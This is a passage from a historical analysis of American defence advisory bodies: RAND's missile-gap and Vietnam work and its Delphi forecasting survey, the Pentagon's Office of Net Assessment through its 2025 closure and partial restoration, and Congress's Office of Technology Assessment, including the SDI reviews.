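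The error came most directly from bad data, which the Air Force supplied to RAND while seeking more bombers and missiles. The Air Force's interests cannot explain all of the error, since the CIA's estimates were also much too high. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer on long-range missiles, though they did poorly on shorter-range ones, so assumptions evidently mattered too. Until January 1960, the Pentagon's published figures described what the Soviet Union could build rather than what it probably would build. RAND likewise planned against a "sensible" enemy who would exploit every American weakness. But the September 1961 estimate suggested that Soviet leaders had probably found their first missile too cumbersome and decided to wait for a better one, which was also sensible.

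RAND's defenders can reasonably reply that the 1956 report's case for protecting American forces did not depend entirely on missiles, because the report had found that Soviet bombers alone could do terrible damage. Wohlstetter also disliked the phrase "missile gap", because it compared the two forces before an attack and ignored what would survive one. But in about 1960 he still wrote that the Eisenhower administration was factually wrong to deny a deterrence gap. Wohlstetter (1974) later pointed out that American intelligence had underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than it had overestimated them. That is a good reason not to assume that threat estimates always run high, but it does not justify the forecasts for 1961.

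### Prisoners and defectors in Vietnam

In 1964 the Pentagon asked RAND why the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, kept fighting. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, two political scientists, led a team that gathered unusually direct evidence by interviewing 145 prisoners, defectors and others who had served with the guerrillas. The team found a disciplined movement whose members largely saw themselves as patriots fighting foreign domination and social injustice, which was discouraging news for a government about to send troops.

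Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on Soviet civil defence, took over the project around the end of 1964 and reached a much more hopeful conclusion. He reported that air and artillery attacks were exhausting the guerrillas and that fewer of them expected to win. He argued that villagers often blamed the Viet Cong for drawing bombs onto their homes, and that many fled to government-controlled areas, which cost the guerrillas food, labour and recruits. He advised keeping up the pressure. McNamara liked the briefings and enlarged the budget, and the project eventually conducted about 2,400 interviews.

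Some of the people interviewed said these things, but defectors are a poor sample of an army. Suppose 100 of 1,000 guerrillas have lost heart, and 20 per cent of those 100 defect, compared with 1 per cent of the other 900. If interviewers speak to every defector, they meet 20 who had lost heart and 9 who had not. Low morale then appears in 69 per cent of the interviews, though it affects only 10 per cent of the force. Prisoners had not chosen to leave, but they had good reason to say what their captors wanted to hear. Even if the interviews showed accurately that bombing frightened people, they would not show that it made them stop fighting.

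Mai Elliott, who worked on the interviews, describes in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010) how the dispute divided RAND. Konrad Kellen, another analyst, read the same transcripts and concluded that the guerrillas were tired and afraid but that bombing could not make them give up. Other colleagues thought Gouré's briefings went well beyond his evidence. RAND removed him from the project in 1967. In January 1968, the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet offensive. They suffered enormous losses, but the war continued for seven more years, until the communists won.

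Kellen reached a better conclusion from the same interviews, so the main problem was Gouré's interpretation, not the biased sample. Anthony Russo, who had worked under Gouré, later accused him of deciding in favour of bombing before studying the interviews. Russo had become a fierce opponent of the war and of RAND, so his accusation is weak evidence of Gouré's motives. The sponsor rewarded Gouré's interpretation with a larger budget, which is better evidence of what officials wanted.

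Some critics overstate RAND's role in the Vietnam War. A ZNetwork review of Alex Abella's history of RAND, for example, calls the escalated bombing a strategy that RAND conceived. But Gouré's early briefings came at about the time the sustained bombing of North Vietnam began, in March 1965, and his interviews mostly concerned attacks in the South. He gave officials reasons to continue what they were already doing. The review's complaint that RAND did too little research on the languages and societies of the countries it advised on is more convincing. Gouré, for example, was an expert on the Soviet Union.

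### The 1964 forecasting survey

RAND could forecast well over short periods. According to Time's *Top Hand at Rand*, it warned the Air Force in June 1957 that the first Soviet satellite would go up around 17 September, and Sputnik launched on 4 October. Forecasting the next half-century was much harder. Olaf Helmer, the mathematician who had suggested hiring social scientists, and Theodore Gordon, an aerospace engineer, surveyed about 80 experts to attempt it in their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964).

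Gordon and Helmer used the *Delphi method*, which RAND had developed to pool experts' judgments without a meeting, where senior or talkative people tend to dominate. Six panels, covering subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation, space and weapons, answered questionnaires over four rounds. Gordon and Helmer first asked each panel which developments to expect, then asked for the date by which each development had an even chance of happening. They sent back the median date and the range containing the middle half of the answers. Experts whose answers fell outside that range had to give reasons or change their answers, and the others saw those reasons without knowing who had written them.

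The method does produce agreement. In an earlier RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. But nobody could check whether the true number lay in the narrower range. The 1964 forecasts were easier to test, because they had dates. The table lists some of them, with the experts' median dates rounded.

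| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap contraception | 1970 | Correct; the pill was already on sale |
| Organ transplants or artificial replacements | Early 1970s | Roughly correct |
| Shops linked to banks to check credit and record sales | Mid-1970s | Roughly correct; common by the 1980s |
| Central stores of data with wide access | About 1980 | Early services existed; wide access came with the web in the 1990s |
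| Office automation displacing a quarter of the workforce | Mid-1970s | Did not happen |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | Late 1970s | Decades late |
| Robots in wide use for household and other services | Late 1980s | Did not happen |
| A machine scoring above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | More than 30 years late |
| Permanent base on the Moon | Early 1980s | Did not happen |
| Controlled fusion power | Mid-1980s | Did not happen |

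The experts also expected a world population of 4.3 billion in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000. The actual figures were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion.

The panel predicted uses for existing computers well. Linking a shop to a bank mainly required cheaper computers and more telephone lines. But translating text and passing intelligence tests required a machine that could handle ordinary language, and in 1964 nobody knew how to build one. The panel treated this unsolved scientific problem as if it needed only a few more years of engineering. Its mistake about space was partly political, since a Moon base depended on Congress continuing to spend at the rate of the early 1960s.

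The method was mostly to blame. No sponsor had much to gain from a particular date for household robots, and no better data on the future was available. When panelists share their reasons, they can correct one person's ignorance but not a mistake they all make. About half the respondents had ties to RAND, so they probably shared more assumptions than 80 independent experts would have. Seeing the median also encourages people to move towards it, whether or not they have learned anything, so the spread of final answers makes the group look more certain than it should be.

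### Did RAND assume rational opponents?

Abella argued in *Soldiers of Reason* (2008) that these were symptoms of a deeper fault. He wrote that RAND's analysts treated whatever they could not measure as unimportant, and that the one science they never mastered was "the knowledge of the human psyche". The charge has an obvious basis in game theory, in which, as American Heritage explains, each player assumes that the other will make his best move and chooses accordingly. An analyst who thinks this way may misjudge an enemy who is confused, proud or willing to die for a cause.

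RAND's best work examined this assumption. Schelling's model of surprise attack included the chance that one side would attack through madness or accident, and the fail-safe procedure for bombers was meant to deal with human and mechanical error. Roberta Wohlstetter's RAND study of Pearl Harbor, which the 1956 report on the bombers drew on, showed how badly a government could misread its enemy. In November 1941, American staff officers had thought an early Japanese attack unlikely because it would be too risky for Japan. Japanese planners had been debating whether the odds at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 for or against them. Most thought the odds were against them, but Japan attacked anyway.

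Vietnam also fits Abella's argument poorly, because RAND sent people to ask the guerrillas about their motives. Zasloff, Donnell and Kellen understood those motives fairly well, but officials preferred Gouré's account.

Abella's criticism of RAND is more persuasive on what opponents wanted than on whether they were rational. He found almost no debate inside RAND about the nature of the Soviet Union. Ellsberg similarly remembers colleagues seeing Soviet leaders as Hitlers with nuclear weapons, who would make every effort to be able to destroy or blackmail the United States. Allowing for accidents and reckless gambles does not test that belief. A perfectly rational Soviet government with more modest aims would have built only a few bad missiles, as the real one did. RAND could have asked one team to explain Soviet behaviour on the assumption that Moscow did not want to attack. The slow pace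 of Soviet missile tests, which CIA scientists had noticed by the summer of 1958, would have been a good place to start.

### How RAND lost its freedom

RAND's original contract had let it choose many of its own subjects, but by the late 1950s its choices were causing political trouble. In 1958 it published *Strategic Surrender*, a study of the conditions under which countries had surrendered in the past. Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of the missile gap, and other presidential hopefuls used it to accuse the Eisenhower administration of weakness. The Senate voted 88 to 2 to bar federal money for studies of an American surrender. Prasad and Schneider report that the episode made RAND's managers more cautious, because a deliberate misreading of one study could now threaten future funding.

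Analysts also faced pressure inside RAND. In 1963 Collbohm asked Wohlstetter to resign and fired him when he refused. The reasons given in the ZNetwork review include Wohlstetter's disagreements with the Air Force, his support for Kennedy and McNamara, and his complaints that RAND had become stultifying. Brodie, a rival who resented him, also encouraged the dismissal. Even so, RAND fired its most influential strategist partly for holding views its main client disliked.

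Working for more clients made RAND less dependent on the Air Force but did not restore its earlier freedom. Each new contract took time to negotiate, and analysts could no longer move as easily between projects. Congress tightened the rules further in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. A general grant to study whatever seemed important became much harder to justify.

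Collbohm wanted RAND to remain a military institution, and in 1965 he turned down a request from the federal education office for research on teaching. RAND's board disagreed and eventually pushed him out. The ZNetwork review instead attributes his departure to the quarrel between McNamara and the Air Force, to which Collbohm was loyal. The two explanations are compatible, since a president devoted to one client was an obstacle to finding others. Under his successor, Henry Rowen, social science grew to almost half of RAND's projects by 1972.

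When RAND moved into social policy, New York's mayor, John Lindsay, asked it to help improve the city's police, who were facing scandals over corruption and brutality. RAND found that when officers were charged with a crime or with abusing a citizen, fewer than 5 per cent of cases ended in anything worse than a reprimand. Someone leaked the findings to the *New York Times*. Many police officers decided that RAND was speaking for the mayor, and their unions pressured it into retracting its proposals. The Air Force had sometimes disliked RAND's conclusions, but had usually argued about them in private.

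Prasad and Schneider treat the move into social policy as a main cause of RAND's decline, which is a little harsh. From 1974 RAND ran a large experiment that assigned families at random to different health insurance plans. People who had to pay part of the cost used less medical care, with little effect on the average person's health, and economists still cite the results. RAND could do excellent work on domestic policy, but it had become harder for staff to pursue ideas freely.

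The leak of the *Pentagon Papers* damaged RAND's access to secrets, the other thing that had set it apart. McNamara had commissioned this classified history of American decisions on Vietnam in 1967, and RAND held a copy. In 1969 Ellsberg, who had contributed to the history and now opposed the war, began secretly photocopying it with Russo's help. The *New York Times* started publishing it in June 1971. In response, the Defense Department had the Air Force take custody of the classified documents at RAND's offices, and the scandal forced Rowen to resign.

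RAND survived because its sponsors still needed the work, but the leak showed that an analyst with access to secrets could find that officials were misleading the public and have no approved way of saying so. In October 1969, Ellsberg, Kellen and four colleagues had tried a legal route by writing a public letter that urged withdrawal from Vietnam within a year. RAND allowed them to send it, though many of their colleagues were furious and feared that RAND would lose contracts.

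The end of the Cold War removed the opponent that RAND knew best. Jean-Loup Samaan's *The RAND Corporation (1989–2009)* (2012) describes how RAND had to find new subjects and compete with many other institutes for the attention of the Pentagon and the armed services. Samaan argues that RAND's strategic ideas depended heavily on what those customers wanted and on rivalries among them. That fits the growth of contract work since the 1960s, but RAND's staff still raised some important questions early. In 1993 John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt published "Cyberwar Is Coming!", and three colleagues made one of the first prominent cases for expanding NATO into eastern Europe.

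## The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, 1973–2026

Andrew Marshall, who had joined RAND in 1949 and was one of its longest-serving analysts, became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment on 16 November 1973. He stayed until 5 January 2015, when he was 93. His dates as director come from the OSD Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026). The office wrote *net assessments*, long-range comparisons of rival countries' military strengths, weaknesses and trends. It wrote them mainly for the secretary of defense, and much of the work was secret.

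The office had about a dozen staff and a budget of about $20 million a year, according to Andrew Krepinevich's *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, puts the cost at $10 million to $20 million. Even at $250,000 each, twelve staff would cost only $3 million a year, so most of the money evidently went to outside think tanks, universities and consultants. This outside work allowed the small staff to cover a great many subjects, but it later caused much of the office's trouble.

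The office filled a gap between agencies. The CIA studied foreign forces but generally avoided judging American ones, and the armed services knew their own forces but had budgets to defend. In 1970 a review panel recommended that the secretary of defense have a small group to compare American and foreign forces. Marshall began this work in 1972 on the National Security Council staff, under Henry Kissinger. The next year James Schlesinger, Marshall's friend from RAND, became secretary, and he and Kissinger agreed to put the office in the Pentagon.

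### How a net assessment works

Marshall had explained in a 1966 RAND paper, "Problems of Estimating Military Power", why counting soldiers, tanks and aircraft does not measure power. What they can do depends on whom they are fighting, where, and how well their side can supply and command them.

A net assessment usually covers one military competition, such as the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in central Europe. The analysts first compare the two sides' current forces, including training, supply and tactics as well as weapons. They then follow the trends over ten or twenty years, because a country that is catching up faces different choices from one that is losing its lead.

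Next they look for asymmetries, which are differences in how the two sides do similar jobs. American submarines, for example, were quieter than Soviet ones for most of the Cold War, and the Soviet navy used much of its fleet to protect its own missile submarines near home. Such differences may show where one side has an advantage it can press. The analysts also try to reconstruct how the rival judges the balance, because deterring Soviet leaders depended on how they saw it, and they might see promise in an attack that American analysts thought hopeless.

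The assessment ends with the main uncertainties and a few problems or opportunities for the secretary to consider. It does not recommend how many tanks to buy. Marshall wrote in a 1972 memorandum that the work should be diagnostic, and he left it to others to decide what to do.

Unlike systems analysis, which starts from a set task such as destroying a list of Soviet targets at the lowest cost, net assessment has no fixed task. It also treats the opponent differently. RAND's bomber studies had assumed a "sensible" enemy, but Marshall came to think that Soviet forces were largely the product of big organisations with their own habits, budgets and rivalries, so predicting them required studying those organisations.

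This approach is more realistic about opponents than systems analysis but harder to check. A critic can rerun a systems analysis with different assumptions and see whether the answer changes. Net assessment has no formula, so two competent analysts can read the same evidence differently, and it may take twenty years to find out which was right. The Pentagon did adopt at least the language of net assessment. Paul Bracken's "Net Assessment: A Practical Guide" (2006) advised military officers to learn it so that they wouldn't be at a disadvantage with the department's civilian leaders.

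### The Soviet military burden

One of the office's better-documented efforts concerned the *burden*, the share of Soviet output that went to the military. In the early 1970s the CIA put the burden at about 6 per cent of gross national product, close to the American figure. CIA analysts counted Soviet weapons and troops, estimated their cost in roubles, and divided the total by an estimate of Soviet output.

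Marshall and Schlesinger found the CIA's figure of 6 per cent hard to believe. The CIA also thought that the Soviet economy was only a little over half the size of the American one, and that the Soviet military effort was at least as large as the American effort. If the United States spends 6 units out of an economy of 100, a rival with an economy of 50 has to spend 12 per cent to match it. This check is rough, partly because the Soviet Union paid its conscripts almost nothing, but it suggests that 6 per cent was much too low.

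In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet GNP spent on defence, to between 11 and 13 per cent. It did so because new evidence indicated that Soviet weapons cost about twice as many roubles as its analysts had assumed, not because it had found many more weapons. The higher costs meant that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than they had looked.

Marshall thought the new figure was still too low. Igor Birman, an economist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union, argued that the CIA overestimated the country's output and living standards. There were also indirect costs, such as civil defence, factory capacity that managers kept idle for wartime, and support for allies. The table uses invented numbers to show how such corrections add up, with the original estimate of Soviet output set at 100.

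| Assumption | Military cost | Soviet output | Burden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original estimate | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Weapons and troops cost twice as much | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Output is also a quarter smaller | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| Indirect costs add 5 | 17 | 75 | 23% |

By the mid-1980s the CIA's figure was about 15 to 17 per cent, while Marshall believed the true figure was well above 20. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that it had been about 20 per cent. That is much closer to Marshall's view than to the CIA's of the early 1970s, but it does not settle the argument, because Soviet officials set prices by decree and even Moscow had no reliable way to work out what its forces cost. Marshall was also not solely responsible for the 1976 revision, since the CIA had obtained new information about the Soviet defence budget from inside the country.

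The number affected what a secretary of defense could sensibly do. At 6 per cent, the Soviet Union could keep building for decades, but at 25 per cent, a long competition favoured the United States, and it made sense to choose weapons that were expensive to counter. Marshall's favourite example was the bomber. Suppose a new American bomber costs $1 billion a year and leads Moscow to spend another $2 billion a year on radar and fighters. If the Soviet economy is 40 per cent as large as the American one, the Soviet Union spends five times as large a share of its output, on equipment that cannot attack the United States.

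President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 anyway. Ronald Reagan revived it in 1981, and in 1986 his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, adopted Marshall's general approach under the name "competitive strategies". Its effect on the Soviet Union is hard to judge. Moscow had a separate air defence service with a large budget of its own, and the organisational habit that made its spending predictable might have kept that spending nearly as high whatever bombers the Americans built.

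### Precision weapons and China

After the 1991 Gulf War, Marshall asked Krepinevich, then an Army officer on his staff, whether precision weapons were changing war as much as some Soviet officers had predicted. Since the late 1970s, these officers had been writing about networks of sensors and long-range missiles that could find and destroy armoured forces far behind the front. They thought such weapons might replace small nuclear weapons for some tasks.

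Krepinevich's 1992 study, *The Military-Technical Revolution*, concluded that the Soviet officers were broadly right, but that armed forces would need new organisations and new ways of fighting as well as the weapons. The study compared the early 1990s to the years after the First World War. Britain had introduced the tank in 1916, but Germany used tanks to overrun France in 1940. An early American lead in precision weapons might disappear in the same way.

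The central forecast held up well. Guided weapons made up about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the Gulf War, and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study also warned that other countries would acquire such weapons and threaten the ports and airfields that American forces depended on. Wohlstetter's team had found much the same weakness in overseas bomber bases, but with guided weapons an attacker no longer needed an atomic bomb to exploit it. China has since built a large missile force that can threaten these ports and airfields.

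Most of these ideas came from outside the office. Soviet theorists had described the change first, and American engineers had been developing the weapons since the 1970s. Marshall's staff recognised the importance of this work and gave the Pentagon a vocabulary for discussing it.

Marshall also helped produce a good early forecast about China. In 1988 he and the RAND economist Charles Wolf led a working group for a government commission that Albert Wohlstetter co-chaired. The commission's report, *Discriminate Deterrence*, said China might have the second- or third-largest economy in the world by 2010. China's economy became the second-largest in 2010.

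### What the office missed

The same projections assumed that the Soviet Union would still exist in 2010, but it broke up in December 1991. Marshall had argued for years that the Soviet economy was weaker than the CIA believed, yet like almost everyone else, he did not conclude that the state might soon collapse.

The work on precision weapons also helped little in the wars the United States fought after 2001. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks and then spent years fighting insurgents who hid among civilians and offered few targets for long-range missiles. The office looked twenty or thirty years ahead and could reasonably leave planning for the next war to others, but many of Marshall's admirers had presented precision weapons as the future of war in general.

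The political scientist Michael Desch argued more broadly in "Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall" (2014) that Marshall's reputation exceeded his record and that the office tended to exaggerate threats. The burden estimate is a partial exception. A high burden meant the Soviet Union was spending more than the CIA thought, which sounds alarming, but also that it was poorer and under greater strain.

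### Why the office's influence is hard to measure

Krepinevich credits the office with "crucial and sometimes paradigm-shifting insights". He has an interest in its reputation, because he worked for Marshall and then ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that did a good deal of its work under contract to the office. Krepinevich and Barry Watts, another former member of Marshall's staff, also wrote the fullest history of the office, *The Last Warrior* (2015). Many of the people who know enough to judge the office were trained or funded by it.

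Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can read about the successes that former staff describe but usually not the assessments that went nowhere. If an office commissions 100 studies of unlikely futures, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, about five will eventually look prophetic even without special insight. The Office of Net Assessment did pay for speculative work of this kind. A 2003 paper by the consultants Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall described a scenario of abrupt climate change in which storms made The Hague unliveable by 2007. They presented it as unlikely but plausible, so it is unfair to call it a failed forecast. By the same standard, a scenario of this kind that came true should not be counted as a successful forecast.

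Even a sympathetic secretary could not always act on Marshall's advice. In early 2001 Donald Rumsfeld asked him to lead a review of American strategy. The services resisted the changes they expected it to recommend, and most of their large weapons programmes survived.

Researchers could learn more if the Pentagon released every assessment from one past period, along with a record of who read them. They could then compare the assessments with CIA estimates from the same time and look for decisions that changed afterwards. The burden estimate is more persuasive than most claims for the office because researchers can already make part of this comparison.

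### Contracts and missing assessments

Marshall's office came close to being moved or closed several times. In 1997 the secretary of defense, William Cohen, planned to move it to the National Defense University, and in 2013 the Pentagon considered closing it to save money. Marshall had friends in Congress and the press, many of them former staff, and both times the office stayed in the Pentagon.

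Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded him in May 2015. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), then-Defense Secretary Ashton Carter wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as the usual long-range studies. The near-term work may have made the office more useful to Carter, but many people at the Pentagon were already doing it.

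Complaints about the office's contracts grew under Baker. One of its outside researchers, Stefan Halper, was an academic who had also been an FBI informant during the bureau's investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the office had not kept enough documents to show that Halper did all his work as required under his contracts, which were worth about $1 million. This was a serious record-keeping failure, but it does not show that the office paid him for anything other than research. *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025), a hostile account in the partisan magazine The Federalist, treats these contracts as the most important fact about the office.

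The other complaint was that the office had neglected its main job, writing net assessments. On 7 February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who had pursued the matter for years, wrote to the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask whether the office was still necessary. He asked for information about the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and about ten years of contracts. If the office had largely stopped writing net assessments, its defenders were praising work that had ended well before Marshall retired. The Pentagon could answer this complaint without releasing secrets by publishing how many assessments the office finished each year.

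### The closure of March 2025

On 13 March 2025 Hegseth signed a memorandum abolishing the office. Civilian staff were to move to other jobs in the department, military staff were to return to their services, and officials were to end all the office's contracts. The memorandum also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities.

The savings were small. The Independent reported a claim that closing the office would save more than $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell cited "accountability and efficiency" and the need to concentrate on the most pressing problems, and did not mention Halper. The Hill's opinion article *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025) called the decision "vendetta-driven". Given Grassley's letter five weeks earlier, the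 contracts were probably part of the reason, but cost-cutting was under way across the government and may also have contributed.

Critics in Asia worried about how the closure would affect the Pentagon's comparison of the United States with China. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and make miscalculation more likely. That is plausible if the office was still doing good long-range work on China, but the Pentagon had less to lose if Grassley's suspicions were right.

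The closure showed how exposed the office was. The historians' list records that Hegseth abolished it "by administrative action", meaning he did not need a vote in Congress. Having one main reader had given Marshall unusual access, but it also left the office open to being closed quickly if that reader was unsympathetic.

### What exists now

On 24 October 2025, more than six months after the rebuilding plan was due, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form with a smaller budget.

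The Pentagon's historians have not recorded the office's restoration. Their July 2026 list still gives 13 March 2025 as the end of both the office and the post of director, with Baker as the last director. The August edition (OSD Historical Office, 2026) has the same entry. The July list of current officials names no director of net assessment, though the historians warn that it is not comprehensive. If the restored office has a more junior head, that would explain why no director appears, but not why the entry, which may be out of date, still describes the office as abolished.

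The office's research budget has hardly changed since 2023. The Department of Defense's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (April 2026) lists about $2.9 million for the office's research in fiscal year 2025, $3.5 million in 2026 and a request for $3.3 million in 2027. These are amounts the department may commit, so they do not prove that it spent the money. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a summary of the same budget line by a company that compiles government budget data, shows $3.3 million in 2023 and $3.4 million in 2024.

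That continuity is weaker evidence of a working office than it looks. The Pentagon's 2026 request still included the line, even though the office was officially closed when the request was released on 30 June 2025. The line also covers only part of the office's cost. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Operation and Maintenance, Defense-Wide Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 President’s Budget* lists the office among those that also draw on a separate account for running costs, which could have been cut without affecting the research line.

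Given the Post's report and the continued funding, a smaller Office of Net Assessment probably exists, without a director of Marshall's standing. Neither the historians' list nor the research budget shows who runs it, how many people work there or whether the secretary reads its work.

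## The Office of Technology Assessment and JASON: advice to Congress and to the Pentagon

Andrew Marshall's office wrote mainly for the secretary of defense. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1972–1995) had to satisfy 535 members of Congress from two parties. JASON, a group of academic scientists who have advised the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960, works for whichever agencies pay for its summer studies. Both OTA and JASON drew on more experts than they could have employed full-time. OTA kept a permanent staff to organise its experts and write the reports, while JASON's members do the research themselves during university holidays.

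### A technical office for Congress

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that when Congress considered a scientific programme, its expert witnesses were often the scientists who had thought of it and would spend the money. Congress, unlike the president, had no science advisers of its own. In October 1972 it passed the Technology Assessment Act, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that many people saw the new office as part of a congressional effort to reassert itself against Richard Nixon.

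*Technology assessment* is the study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options it raises. The act told OTA to identify those effects, trace their causes where possible and compare other ways of reaching the same goal. OTA then described the advantages and drawbacks of each option and left the choice to Congress. RAND's bomber study had recommended a basing system, but if OTA had recommended an option, it would have been taking sides in a vote. Richard Sclove, a later critic, objected that the approach could make policy analysis look more objective than it was, because someone still had to decide which effects mattered. For example, a study of a dam that counts electricity and flood control but leaves out fishing favours some people over others.

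A board of six senators and six representatives controlled the office, with three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove him early. A full assessment could begin only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board. A committee's senior minority member could request one only through the chair.

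Quarrels arose despite this arrangement. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set his own broad agenda and lasted barely a year, according to an encyclopedia article, *Office of Technology Assessment*. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, went back to answering committees' requests, and Congress gradually came to accept the office.

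### From request to release

*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) described how OTA produced its reports. Warner, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, was hostile to OTA's work on missile defence but thought its quality controls were as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies.

OTA's staff first talked to committee aides about what they needed, and often suggested the study that a committee then requested. The board usually approved proposals without much debate, because aides had settled disagreements beforehand. OTA then assigned a small team, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups met about three times to criticise the work. Contractors in universities and companies wrote large parts of it. As many as 75 to 100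 outsiders might review a draft, though the team decided which criticisms to accept. The director and then the board had to approve the final text.

A full OTA report took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000. OTA completed 15 to 20 a year, so these reports must have used between half and two-thirds of its 1984 budget of $14.8 million. The annual budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. From 1985 Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, and OTA added temporary staff and contractors. It produced about 750 publications in all, including short papers and workshop proceedings.

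### Ashton Carter's paper on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defenses that would end the threat from nuclear missiles. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter to write a background paper. Carter, who later became defense secretary, had worked for OTA and was then at MIT.

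*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) examined lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might destroy missiles in their *boost phase*, the first few minutes of flight, while their engines are burning. A missile is then easy to see, fairly fragile and still carrying all its warheads. The American MX missile burned for three minutes and the Soviet SS-18 for five. But studies for the Pentagon showed that a missile about the size of the MX, carrying a quarter less payload, could burn out in less than a minute, while still inside the atmosphere, where some of the proposed beams could not reach it.

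Any warheads that got through would have to be stopped later, and Carter used an example to show why this is much harder for cities than for missile silos. Suppose the Soviet Union has ten warheads, and the United States has ten silos and wants to save one. The attacker sends one warhead to each silo. The defender secretly picks a silo to protect and needs only one perfect interceptor. Now suppose there are ten cities and the United States wants to save them all. The attacker can send all ten warheads to any one city, so each city needs ten interceptors, or 100 in total. If the Soviet Union doubles its warheads, the defender needs one more interceptor for the silos but 100 more for the cities.

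Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". He did not rule out an imperfect defence, for example to protect silos, but said the decision to build one depended on strategic goals about which informed people disagreed. He noted that the administration had not made clear which goal it was pursuing.

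The Pentagon formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". Gibbons asked three outsiders to review the paper and the criticisms: the physicist Charles Townes, the former Pentagon official William Perry, and Glenn Kent, the retired Air Force general whose study for McNamara had found that offence dominated defence. They praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to strategic defence, which is a fair complaint about how Gibbons chose them. But he does not describe any of the technical errors he says the paper contained. Carter's main conclusion has also held up well, since no country has come close to building a near-perfect defence against a large nuclear attack.

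The critics had a stronger case about procedure. The paper cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend without the board's approval, and the board never formally reviewed it. An Army office looked at a draft and warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to other agencies, but OTA published it without a formal security clearance. Board members received it on Monday 23 April 1984, a senator released it on Tuesday, and Gibbons read long passages to a Senate committee on Wednesday. Many people then took one consultant's paper for OTA's official view. Senator Ted Stevens had warned Gibbons a month earlier that taking up such partisan issues might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

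OTA's later reports on the subject went through the full process. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*, OTA's 1985 assessment found that missile defences, combined with a change in how the United States based its missiles, could protect "a substantial fraction" of American offensive weapons from a first strike. This finding was more favourable to the programme than most readers of Carter's paper would have expected.

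In December 1985 Congress passed a law ordering a further study. The advisory panel included executives from military contractors as well as prominent sceptics, and SDI's chief scientist attended as an observer. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found that, on optimistic assumptions, a first system might be ready between 1995 and 2000, and that it might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them. It also found that nobody in the programme had seriously studied what would happen if both countries put such defences in space. That could raise the old problem of crisis stability, because each side might gain a great deal by attacking the other's satellites first.

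OTA delivered the classified version in August 1987, 20 months after Congress asked for it, then spent another seven months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The Pentagon refused to release the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system, so OTA printed only their tables of contents and summarised the conclusions elsewhere. Critics often called OTA slow, and in this case they were right, but the Pentagon caused a good part of the delay.

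### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in forty years, and promised to cut the cost of government, including Congress. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a study written when OTA's closure was still only a plan, records the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, praised OTA's professionals but said other agencies did the same work. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

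Saving money was a motive, since the new majority also cut the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, by about a quarter. But OTA cost roughly 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself, so the savings were tiny. Closing it mainly let Republicans show that they were willing to abolish an entire agency, starting with one of Congress's own.

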